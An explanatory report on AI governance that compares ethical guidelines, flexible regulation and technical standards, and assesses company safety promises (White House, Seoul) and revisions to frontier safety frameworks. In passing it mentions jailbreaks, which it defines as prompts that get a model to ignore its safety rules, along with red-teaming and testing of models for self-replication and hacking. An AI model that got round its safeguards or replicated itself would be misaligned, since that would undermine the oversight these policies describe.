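# Ethical guidelines, flexible regulation and international safety standards for AI: enforceability, effect and global coordination

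## Three approaches to governing AI and the terms for comparing them

AI governance is the rules, institutions and practices through which governments, companies and other organisations try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is recent. Gutierrez and Marchant, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, counted 634 non-binding AI programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90 per cent of them from 2017 to 2019. Binding law came more slowly. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, expected no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, barring a disaster. The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law in 2024 without a disaster prompting it.

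Governments and companies now rely on three approaches to governing AI. An ethical guideline is a published statement of values or principles, such as fairness or human oversight, with no penalty for ignoring it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, adopted one such guideline, its AI Principles, in 2019. Flexible regulation is government oversight that sets goals or procedures, lets firms decide how to comply, and can be revised as the technology changes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 largely works this way. A technical standard is a documented specification, test method or management procedure agreed by the members of a recognised standards body. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, which two international standards bodies published in 2023.

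Suppose a developer is about to release a model that may be able to find serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, which would help both the people who repair that software and those who attack it. Someone asks the developer to let outsiders test the model first. Under an ethical guideline, the developer would accept a general responsibility for the model's safety and decide for itself whether that required an outside test. Under flexible regulation, it would show a government authority that it had assessed and reduced the risk, through outside testing or another method it could defend. Under a technical standard, it would follow a written procedure that specifies who counts as an independent tester, what the testers try and how they report the results.

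### Soft law and hard law

Hard law is binding and can be enforced by courts or regulators. Soft law consists of norms that set expectations for developers but that no court or regulator can enforce directly. The division is useful but coarse. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) classes standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles all as soft law, which puts a one-page statement of values in the same category as a detailed test procedure.

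*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a finer measure, which later writers often credit to two of the paper's five authors, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. The paper focuses on agreements between states, but the measure also fits rules for companies, and the paper's first example of hard law is an American statute that caps emissions of a pollutant. The measure places a rule on three dimensions, each a matter of degree, that can vary independently.

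Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. An unconditional duty ranks highest. A text whose drafters expressly deny any intention to be bound ranks lowest, and recommendations and guidelines rank just above it.

Precision is how unambiguously a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. When a rule is least precise, nobody can tell whether a given act complies. A more precise rule is not necessarily stricter. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, motorists usually drive at 50 miles an hour and take "slowly" to mean ten below their normal speed. An instruction to drive slowly would then restrict them more than a limit of 55.

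Delegation is the extent to which third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps add to it. It is strong where there is a court with general jurisdiction and weak where there is only a forum for the parties to negotiate.

The word "standard" can mislead here because legal theorists and engineers use it differently. Legal theorists use it for a general norm, such as "do not drive recklessly", whose meaning a court settles afterwards on the facts. They contrast it with a "rule", such as a numerical speed limit. Engineers' technical standards are usually much closer to rules in this sense.

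| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Low | Low | Low |
| EU AI Act | High | Mixed | High |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Low | High | Low |

The OECD principles are a recommendation in general language, and no tribunal can rule that a company has broken them. The AI Act binds companies, and regulators and courts can interpret it, but many of its requirements are broad and let companies choose how to meet them. ISO/IEC 42001 is classed here as low in obligation, high in precision and low in delegation, which is how Abbott and colleagues class technical standards in general. The classification fits a little loosely, because an auditor has more to interpret in a procedure for managing AI than in the dimensions of an electrical plug.

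Abbott and colleagues regard high obligation with low precision, when combined with strong delegation, as a common and effective response to uncertainty. They consider it nearly as hard as a rule that is precise from the start. Their example is the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, in which Congress banned conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and left courts and agencies to work out over the years which deals the ban covered. Binding flexible regulation uses the same combination. A legislature that cannot foresee what models will do in three years can impose a general duty now and let a regulator spell it out later. Without a capable regulator the arrangement fails, because the actors a vague norm is meant to govern end up interpreting it themselves, as Abbott and colleagues observe of international norms.

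On the three-dimensional view, an agreement is partly soft if it is weak on any one dimension, so a binding treaty in vague language is soft in one respect. Many legal scholars disagree, holding that a norm either binds or does not. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) traces the disagreement to two points of view. A judge deciding a case needs to know whether a norm binds, while negotiators drafting an instrument see hardness as a scale because they can tighten or loosen the instrument in several ways. The developer's lawyers will likewise want to know whether a rule binds, while an official designing a testing rule faces the same choices as a negotiator.

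### Where the approaches overlap

The same content can move from one approach to another. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights back to the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an EU expert group drew up in 2019. The Act made these requirements legally binding, so companies can no longer ignore them without penalty.

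A law can also rely on a standard. Legislators often state a requirement in general terms and leave engineers in a standards body to write the detail. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard that the European Commission has cited for this purpose) is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is legally voluntary, but a company that departs from it must prove compliance some other way.

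Flexible regulation is not always legally binding. Australia has no AI-specific statute, and in October 2025 it published Guidance for AI Adoption, which sets out six voluntary practices for responsible governance by companies. In Britain, a 2018 House of Lords report recommended a voluntary AI code that could later become the basis for a statute. The approaches could also work together. In the testing example, a guideline could state the aim, a statute could require the testing, and a standard could specify the test.

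Binding rules and soft law can also work against each other. Shaffer and Pollack argue that states unhappy with an existing binding rule sometimes promote new soft law to undermine it. Their example is the long dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified foods.

### Enforceability and effect

A rule is enforceable if someone has the power both to detect a breach and to penalize it. New York City's Local Law 144 provides the power to penalize breaches but very little power to detect them.

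Since July 2023 the law has required employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the result and notify applicants. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the city department that enforces the law depends on complaints and has no power under it to look for breaches, and applicants cannot sue under it. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The test is how much weight the software's output carries in the decision, so two firms with identical software can reach opposite answers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the public pages of 391 employers, as a job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since some may not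 have used such tools and some may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell these employers from violators.

Effect is how much a rule changes conduct or harm from what they would have been without it. Local Law 144 seems to have had some effect, since Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers avoided AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. It is unknown whether applicants benefited. In nearly all the published audits, the tools scored above the level below which discrimination is usually suspected in the US, but *Null Compliance* points out that employers' discretion over what falls under the law may also explain those scores.

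The opposite case is a rule that almost everyone follows even though nobody enforces it. No law requires websites to use HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages, but a site without it would have no visitors. Abbott and colleagues call such norms coordination standards, which people have reason to follow if they expect others to. Outside testing of AI models lacks this property, because a developer that skips the test can still sell its model and may reach the market before a rival that waited.

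Pollution is a closer parallel because there, too, each party gains by leaving the effort to others. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, describes how the states around the North Sea made both binding and non-binding commitments to clean it up. The non-binding commitments were far more ambitious. They set percentage cuts in major pollutants, which made progress easy to check, and senior politicians helped review it. Raustiala judges these commitments fairly effective, and governments later turned some of them into binding rules. The suggested reason is that governments dislike breaching treaties and so write undemanding ones, but are freer to aim high when a target has no legal force. Raustiala concedes that the evidence is not robust, and suspects that the method works best among liberal democracies, which are used to outside scrutiny.

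Marchant adds that breaking a norm no government can enforce may still have consequences. An insurer can refuse cover to a company that ignores a code of conduct, a funder can withhold a grant, and a consumer protection agency can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. But someone has to set up such arrangements, and only about 30 per cent of the programmes in Gutierrez and Marchant's count publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

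Compliance, meaning that conduct matches the rule, is a poor guide to the rule's effect. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. The quotas changed almost nothing, but compliance looked almost perfect until evidence emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) warn in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that because states choose which treaties to write, a high rate of compliance may reflect that choice more than the treaty's influence on their conduct.

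Road traffic shows the reverse. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, but the limit still slows them down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months. However, most of the fast drivers came from other states, and the change may have attracted some of them.

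Compliance and effect can also differ for the developer with the vulnerability-finding model. If it had booked an outside test before anyone asked, it would comply fully with a rule requiring one, but the rule would have no effect. If it would otherwise have run no test and the rule pushed it into a hurried, partial one, it would be in breach, but the rule would have had some effect. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs evidence of what the developer would have done without the rule, which a count of completed tests does not provide.

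### International authorship and worldwide use

A standard may be called "international" because many countries helped write it or because organisations in many countries use it. National standards organisations from many countries took part in writing ISO/IEC 42001, but this doesn't show that companies in those countries use it. The International Labour Organization's convention on occupational safety dates from 1981, and Pasqua notes that many states have ratified it only in recent years. Even where a government has ratified the convention, employers may not follow it.

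A rule written by a single organization can also spread worldwide. The American software company Adobe introduced the PDF format in 1993, and offices around the world relied on it long before ISO published it as an international standard in 2008. Similarly, every leading developer might adopt a test for vulnerability-finding models that one government's testing institute wrote for its own use. It is also possible that delegates from dozens of countries will agree on a test that no leading developer ever runs.

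## Ethical guidelines and what they change

### What the guidelines contain

Companies, governments and professional bodies wrote most of the early ethical guidelines for AI within a few years of each other, and in much the same words. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them, 88 per cent of which had appeared after 2016. Companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from Britain, but none came from an individual African or South American country.

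The three researchers sorted the contents into eleven principles and counted the documents that mentioned each. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Only these five appeared in at least half of the documents, and no principle appeared in all of them. Sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in 6.

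These counts overstate the agreement because each label covers so much. "Justice and fairness" includes bias, diversity, accessibility and the right to redress. Under "transparency", some documents called for developers to disclose source code, while others called for them to disclose how they used data or what a system could not do. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues found disagreement about what each principle means, why it matters, whom and what it applies to, and how to implement it.

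They also found no clear answer to what a developer should do when principles conflict. For example, the developer of a model that finds software vulnerabilities would have to weigh transparency, which is a reason to publish the findings, against non-maleficence, which is a reason to keep them from attackers.

Governments have since agreed on two texts with much wider backing. One is the OECD AI Principles of 2019, which more than forty governments now support. Its five principles for those who build and run AI are inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on subjects such as research funding and workforce training. The OECD revised the text in May 2024, after chatbots and image generators had come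 into wide use. It added misinformation to the list of concerns and a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a longer text, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It covers four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including education, health, gender and the environment. It is more specific than the OECD's text on a few points. It states that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

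Even without penalties, a guideline could change conduct by shaping the habits of the people who build AI, giving critics a standard to apply, or supplying text that legislators later turn into law. The evidence is strongest for the last of these.

### Professional habits

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the best-known test of whether a code changes developers' decisions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions. The experiment's participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience.

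All participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code of ethics, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full one. Everyone then read eleven situations, most based on questions that programmers had posted online, and for each chose one of two actions or "unsure".

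Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the eleven situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 chose to write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

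The experiment does not rule out a modest effect, because with groups this small it could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general exhortation rather than with no message about ethics. Participants also said only what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

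A newer trial had a similar result. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see a multimedia version of the ACM code or not to see it. They found no detectable difference between the two groups' answers to ethical dilemmas. They describe this exposure as passive and suggest that future trials test more active kinds.

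Showing people a code once seems to do little, but codes may do more inside a company that backs them. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), finds that codes improve decisions and behaviour, as do enforcement and support from top management. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, also treats the existence of a code as only one of several influences, along with its content and how often the company communicates it. An employer can discipline someone who breaks its code, but the OECD and UNESCO have no such power over a developer.

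McNamara and colleagues found that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story chose to write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 did. The comparison was small and not randomised, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but people may still learn more from a scandal they remember than from a list of duties.

Individual habits also have limited effect. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that some of the largest ethical questions, such as whether to build a product at all, are business decisions that developers do not make. Even staff whose job is ethics have little influence. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with AI ethics professionals in industry, found that they could win product changes by appealing to regulatory compliance or product quality, but that these appeals were not enough to address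 a wider range of ethical concerns. If that is typical, company principles get part of their force from the law.

Developers now also give much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, and guide them with standing instructions in configuration files. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) searched 40,079 such files from 8,893 public software projects for content that matched Australia's voluntary AI ethics principles. They found some in 61.5 per cent of the projects. Instructions on accountability usually required a human to approve an action, and those on fairness usually dealt with accessibility or translation. Most instructions protected developers and maintainers, and few concerned society or the environment.

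This is weak evidence that guidelines shape habits, because Gao and colleagues counted any instruction whose content fitted a principle. They acknowledge that some of these instructions may simply be good engineering. A programmer who has never heard of the Australian principles may still want to approve changes before an agent makes them. The study also didn't test whether the agents follow the instructions.

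### A yardstick for critics

A guideline helps critics if they can show that a company or government has not followed it, and vague wording makes that hard. A company accused of secrecy can answer that it publishes explanations for its users, which is one of the many meanings of transparency in the documents Jobin and colleagues collected. UNESCO's rejection of social scoring is easier for critics to use, because a government that scores its citizens would find it harder to claim that it complies.

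The philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts that unenforced principles give campaigners a vocabulary they can use, including in court, but denies that this amounts to governance. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi (2026) cites harmful systems in places that had adopted AI ethics principles. These systems include Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used unlawful calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, and SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

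The timing weakens these examples. Robodebt began in 2016 and Australia published its AI principles in 2019, while the Dutch government had been using SyRI for years before it endorsed the OECD's principles. Both schemes were therefore already running, and the principles could hardly have prevented them. The end of SyRI is more telling, because a court in The Hague struck it down in 2020 for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights, which is binding law that a judge could apply.

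Public embarrassment can sometimes change a company's behaviour without a court ruling. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it about a week later, after employees protested against one of its members. Those employees had leverage because Google needed their work. It is hard to say how often critics with less leverage succeed. According to *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), there is still little data even on how organisations interpret and apply the OECD and UNESCO principles.

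### Text for later law

Guidelines have had a clearer influence on legislation. The EU's AI Act took requirements from an expert group's ethics guidelines. The OECD's definition of an "AI system" is easier to trace from one text to another because its wording is distinctive.

The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The European Commission used that phrase in its 2021 draft of the AI Act and added "content" to the list of outputs. In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition to include "content" and replaced human-defined objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones, because a system can learn unstated goals from data. EU legislators, who were then finishing the Act, adopted most of the new wording, as did the negotiators of the Council of Europe's Framework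 Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024.

| Text | Legal force | Objectives | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | None | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| Commission draft, 2021 | Proposal | Human-defined | The same, plus content |
| OECD, 2023 | None | Explicit or implicit | The same, plus content |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding | Explicit or implicit | The same, plus content |
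| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binds states that ratify it | Explicit or implicit | The same, plus content |

The AI Act does not cover software outside this definition, so a phrase from a non-binding text now helps determine which companies have legal duties. UNESCO declined to offer a single definition, reasoning that it would have to change with the technology.

The OECD's effect on the laws is less certain. EU legislators would have had to define AI anyway, and could have written their own definition. The OECD text probably made the laws more alike, which helps companies that sell in several countries. But this similarity is not evidence that the laws came sooner or became stricter. Two laws can also share a definition and still set quite different requirements for the systems it covers.

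### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Doctors also work under broad ethical principles, and in medicine the principles seem to matter. Medical ethics rests on four: respect for patients' autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) finds versions of all four in AI guidelines, together with explainability and accountability. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that the principles guide doctors because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks.

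The most basic support for ethical principles in medicine is a common aim. Doctor and patient both want the patient to get well, and the doctor has a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers mostly work for companies, whose interests can conflict with those of users and of the people a system makes decisions about.

Over generations, doctors have also built up oaths, codes and precedents that spell out what it means to be a good doctor. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared account of what a good developer does.

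Hospitals have ethics committees and review boards with long experience of applying principles to hard cases. AI developers have few proven ways to turn a principle like fairness into a design choice, so two teams can endorse fairness and build systems that treat people in opposite ways.

The remaining support is accountability. A doctor who behaves badly can lose their licence or be sued for malpractice, but software developers generally don't have a licence that can be taken away.

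Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on principles does not guarantee ethical AI and may conceal deep political and moral disagreement. The paper does not propose abandoning principles. Its recommendations include licences for developers of high-risk AI and more attention to the ethics of organisations, as opposed to individuals.

The argument supports well the conclusion that principles cannot guarantee good conduct, but they may still improve it somewhat. *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (Seger, 2022) accepts that high-level principles are a poor starting point for writing detailed rules, and argues that their main value is their influence on the culture in which people develop AI. This influence would be slow, so it is difficult to confirm, and experiments in which people see a code once, like those of McNamara and Kluge Corrêa, could not detect it.

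Some of the supports that were missing in 2019 have also begun to appear. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, though it does not require individual developers to be licensed. The configuration files that Gao and colleagues studied might become a way to put principles into practice, if tests show that agents follow them. The conflict of interest between companies and the people their systems affect is harder to remove, because it comes from how companies earn money.

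### Missing enforcement and ethics washing

About 70 per cent of the soft-law programmes that Gutierrez and Marchant counted disclosed no enforcement mechanism, so most do little to provide the accountability that Mittelstadt finds missing. The count uses an Arizona State University database that covers more than ethical guidelines. *Soft law 2.0*, a summary by the database's compilers, classes 54 per cent of the entries as recommendations or strategies, 25 per cent as principles and 9 per cent as standards.

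Some of the 70 per cent may have had unpublished mechanisms. But the compilers used a broad definition, which covered outside verification but also staff training, an internal committee and the appointment of a "champion" for the issue. None of the last three gives an outsider the power to detect and penalise a breach. Probably well below 30 per cent of the programmes were enforceable in that stricter sense.

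This gap contributes to accusations of ethics washing, which means using ethical language to look responsible without a matching change in conduct, often in the hope of avoiding regulation. The legal scholar Angela Daly explained the motive to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, saying that people are keener to regulate a sector that looks unregulated. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) cites a warning from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, that guidelines often amount to "trust us" corporate self-governance.

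The charge is hard to prove, since a company can write the same guideline sincerely or cynically. A wish to avoid regulation is not proof either. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video-game publishers, who created an age-rating system to keep the government out of their business. Their motive was selfish, but parents still got the ratings. A better test is whether a company's principles have led it to give up something it wanted. The next section applies that test to the safety promises of AI companies.

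### Floridi on the inflation of norms

Governments face similar criticism over their joint declarations on AI. Floridi argues that the number of these declarations does harm, and compares them to money. If a central bank issues more currency while the economy produces no more goods, each note buys less. Similarly, if governments issue more declarations without adding power to enforce them, each one has less influence on what people expect and do.

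The first declaration on a subject can set an agenda, and the second may strengthen it. By the tenth or twentieth, companies and officials have seen many urgent warnings lead to no action, and they reasonably expect the same of the next one. Floridi calls this the crying wolf effect, although here the warnings are true, and people ignore them because nobody acted on the earlier ones.

Floridi thinks these declarations can be worse than having none. The public may believe somebody has AI under control. Campaigners spend scarce time on drafting committees, and politicians can answer demands for binding law by pointing to the declarations they have signed.

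Floridi has long supported soft law and limits the argument to "substitutive" soft law, which takes the place of enforcement. The argument does not apply to "iterative" soft law, which leads step by step to binding rules. Floridi's examples of the iterative kind are the non-binding data protection frameworks that preceded the EU's privacy regulation and the ethics guidelines that preceded the AI Act. Floridi discloses a personal stake in the second example, having led one of the projects behind those guidelines and sat on the expert group that wrote them.

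Floridi looks for four features to distinguish substitutive from iterative texts while they are still in draft: a sunset clause or review mechanism, a timetable for a binding successor, specific responsibilities for named actors, and some duty to monitor or report. A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, though even a text with all four may not produce a binding successor if politicians lose interest. Floridi judges the UNESCO Recommendation substitutive on all four features and the OECD principles arguably iterative.

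Neither verdict fully matches the four features. The UNESCO text has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation, so it does not fail on all four. Legislators used the OECD principles even though these had no timetable for a binding successor. Floridi attributes the difference to the setting, because the OECD already had peer review and the EU could legislate.

The evidence for the inflation itself is indirect. Floridi relies on research showing that people respond less to repeated warnings when nothing follows, and on the technology industry's record between 2004 and 2019, when companies produced many codes and boards that, in his view, never really changed what their top executives did. Neither measures whether a later AI declaration had less influence than an earlier one.

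One objection is that every new field of regulation starts out disorderly. Rules on nuclear technology, for example, took decades to come together after 1945. Floridi replies that AI changes within months or years, and that the powerful actors best able to bring order benefit from the disorder. He adds that his argument would be refuted by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. The Council of Europe's convention did follow years of declarations and borrowed the OECD's definition of AI, but governments might have agreed on a treaty without those declarations.

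## Safety promises made by AI companies

Unlike a general principle, a promise names who will act and what they will do. "AI should be safe" commits nobody to anything, but if a company says it will let outsiders test its next model before release, anyone can later check whether it did. Keeping such a promise may also take time or money, so promises are a fairer test than principles of whether companies give anything up for safety.

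### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. The other commitments concerned labelling AI-generated images and audio, reporting what models can do, studying risks to society, and building AI for problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the commitments as a step towards an executive order and legislation.

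The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, it did not commit a company to anything if its models remained less powerful than GPT-4. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen companies against the text of the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, then looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed about three-quarters of the time. The full team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a commitment to "protecting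 children".

The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 per cent in the longer version of the paper. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

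Wang and colleagues gave the six highest scores to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The Forum's guidance on meeting voluntary commitments may have helped its members. But they were also all among the first seven signatories, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already closer to those seven companies' existing practices. Some of the other ten do little model development, so a promise to protect model weights suited them poorly.

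### What a score based on disclosure can show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Secrecy does not fully explain the low scores, though, because at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security through published information.

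A point can also overstate what a company does. Meta earned a point on child protection for working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its messaging services prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Labelling of AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no image or audio models received the points automatically.

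OpenAI earned every point for red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first commitments, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A yes-or-no indicator can record that testing took place, but not whether anyone had time to act on the results.

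According to the same article, Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer that even a scheme with this exclusion arguably met the commitment.

The scores also do not measure what effect the promises had. For example, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, but a company that wants customers would do that without a promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success and require companies to report, perhaps after six months, what they have done and whether they changed course.

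### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess their models' risks throughout development, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay below them. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each company was to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This policy sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

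Four more companies have signed since. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, according to the latest count by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)*, 2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

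There is some evidence that the promise had an effect. Only three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had detailed policies before Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Several of the other nine published theirs in the fortnight before the Paris summit, which suggests that they were working to the deadline. But publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise, which becomes hard to keep only when a model reaches one of the thresholds.

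Chinese companies have made similar promises to a state-backed industry alliance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and that five others signed an updated version in July 2025. The signatories pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Outsiders would struggle to check whether they do. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

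### How developers have changed their frameworks

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can change them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The leading developers have added duties in some revisions and removed duties in others, and they tend to cite competition when they remove them.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The company also stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability under the framework, saying it would handle the problem through its rules on how people use its products.

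Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to pause training if it could not make a more capable model adequately safe. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was too uncertain to support clear thresholds, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements by itself. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public risk reports, with outside review of some.

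The argument about competition has some merit, because if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, less careful companies may build the same dangerous models. But every developer knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and a promise to pause mattered because a company would be tempted to break it when pausing became costly. If companies drop the promise at that point, it does little to restrain them.

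Other companies have missed their own deadlines or published late. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, issued a draft framework in February 2025 and said a finished version would follow within three months, but did not publish one until August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, which it published some weeks later. Google said this was because the release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The dispute had no clear answer because the commitments do not specify whether an "experimental" model that anyone can use counts as a release.

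In September 2025 Google DeepMind tightened its framework by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company, which it said could be dangerous too.

In May 2025, Anthropic loosened its safety policy so that the measures for its more dangerous models no longer had to stop sophisticated thieves among its own staff. Within about a week, it applied those measures for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. The measures included extra filters on the model's answers and tighter protection of its weights. This is one of the better examples of a framework placing a burden on a company, though the burden was modest and Anthropic still released the model.

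In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic stated that its safety policy had not required this, so the decision is not evidence that the policy had an effect.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

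The chemical industry has a much longer record of safety promises without penalties. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies faced public anger and the prospect of stricter laws. Their trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In the programme's first decade, members largely assessed themselves and faced no explicit sanctions for falling short.

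*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with non-members. It used the toxic chemical releases that American plants must report to the government, so it did not rely on what members said about themselves. It weighted the releases by toxicity and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

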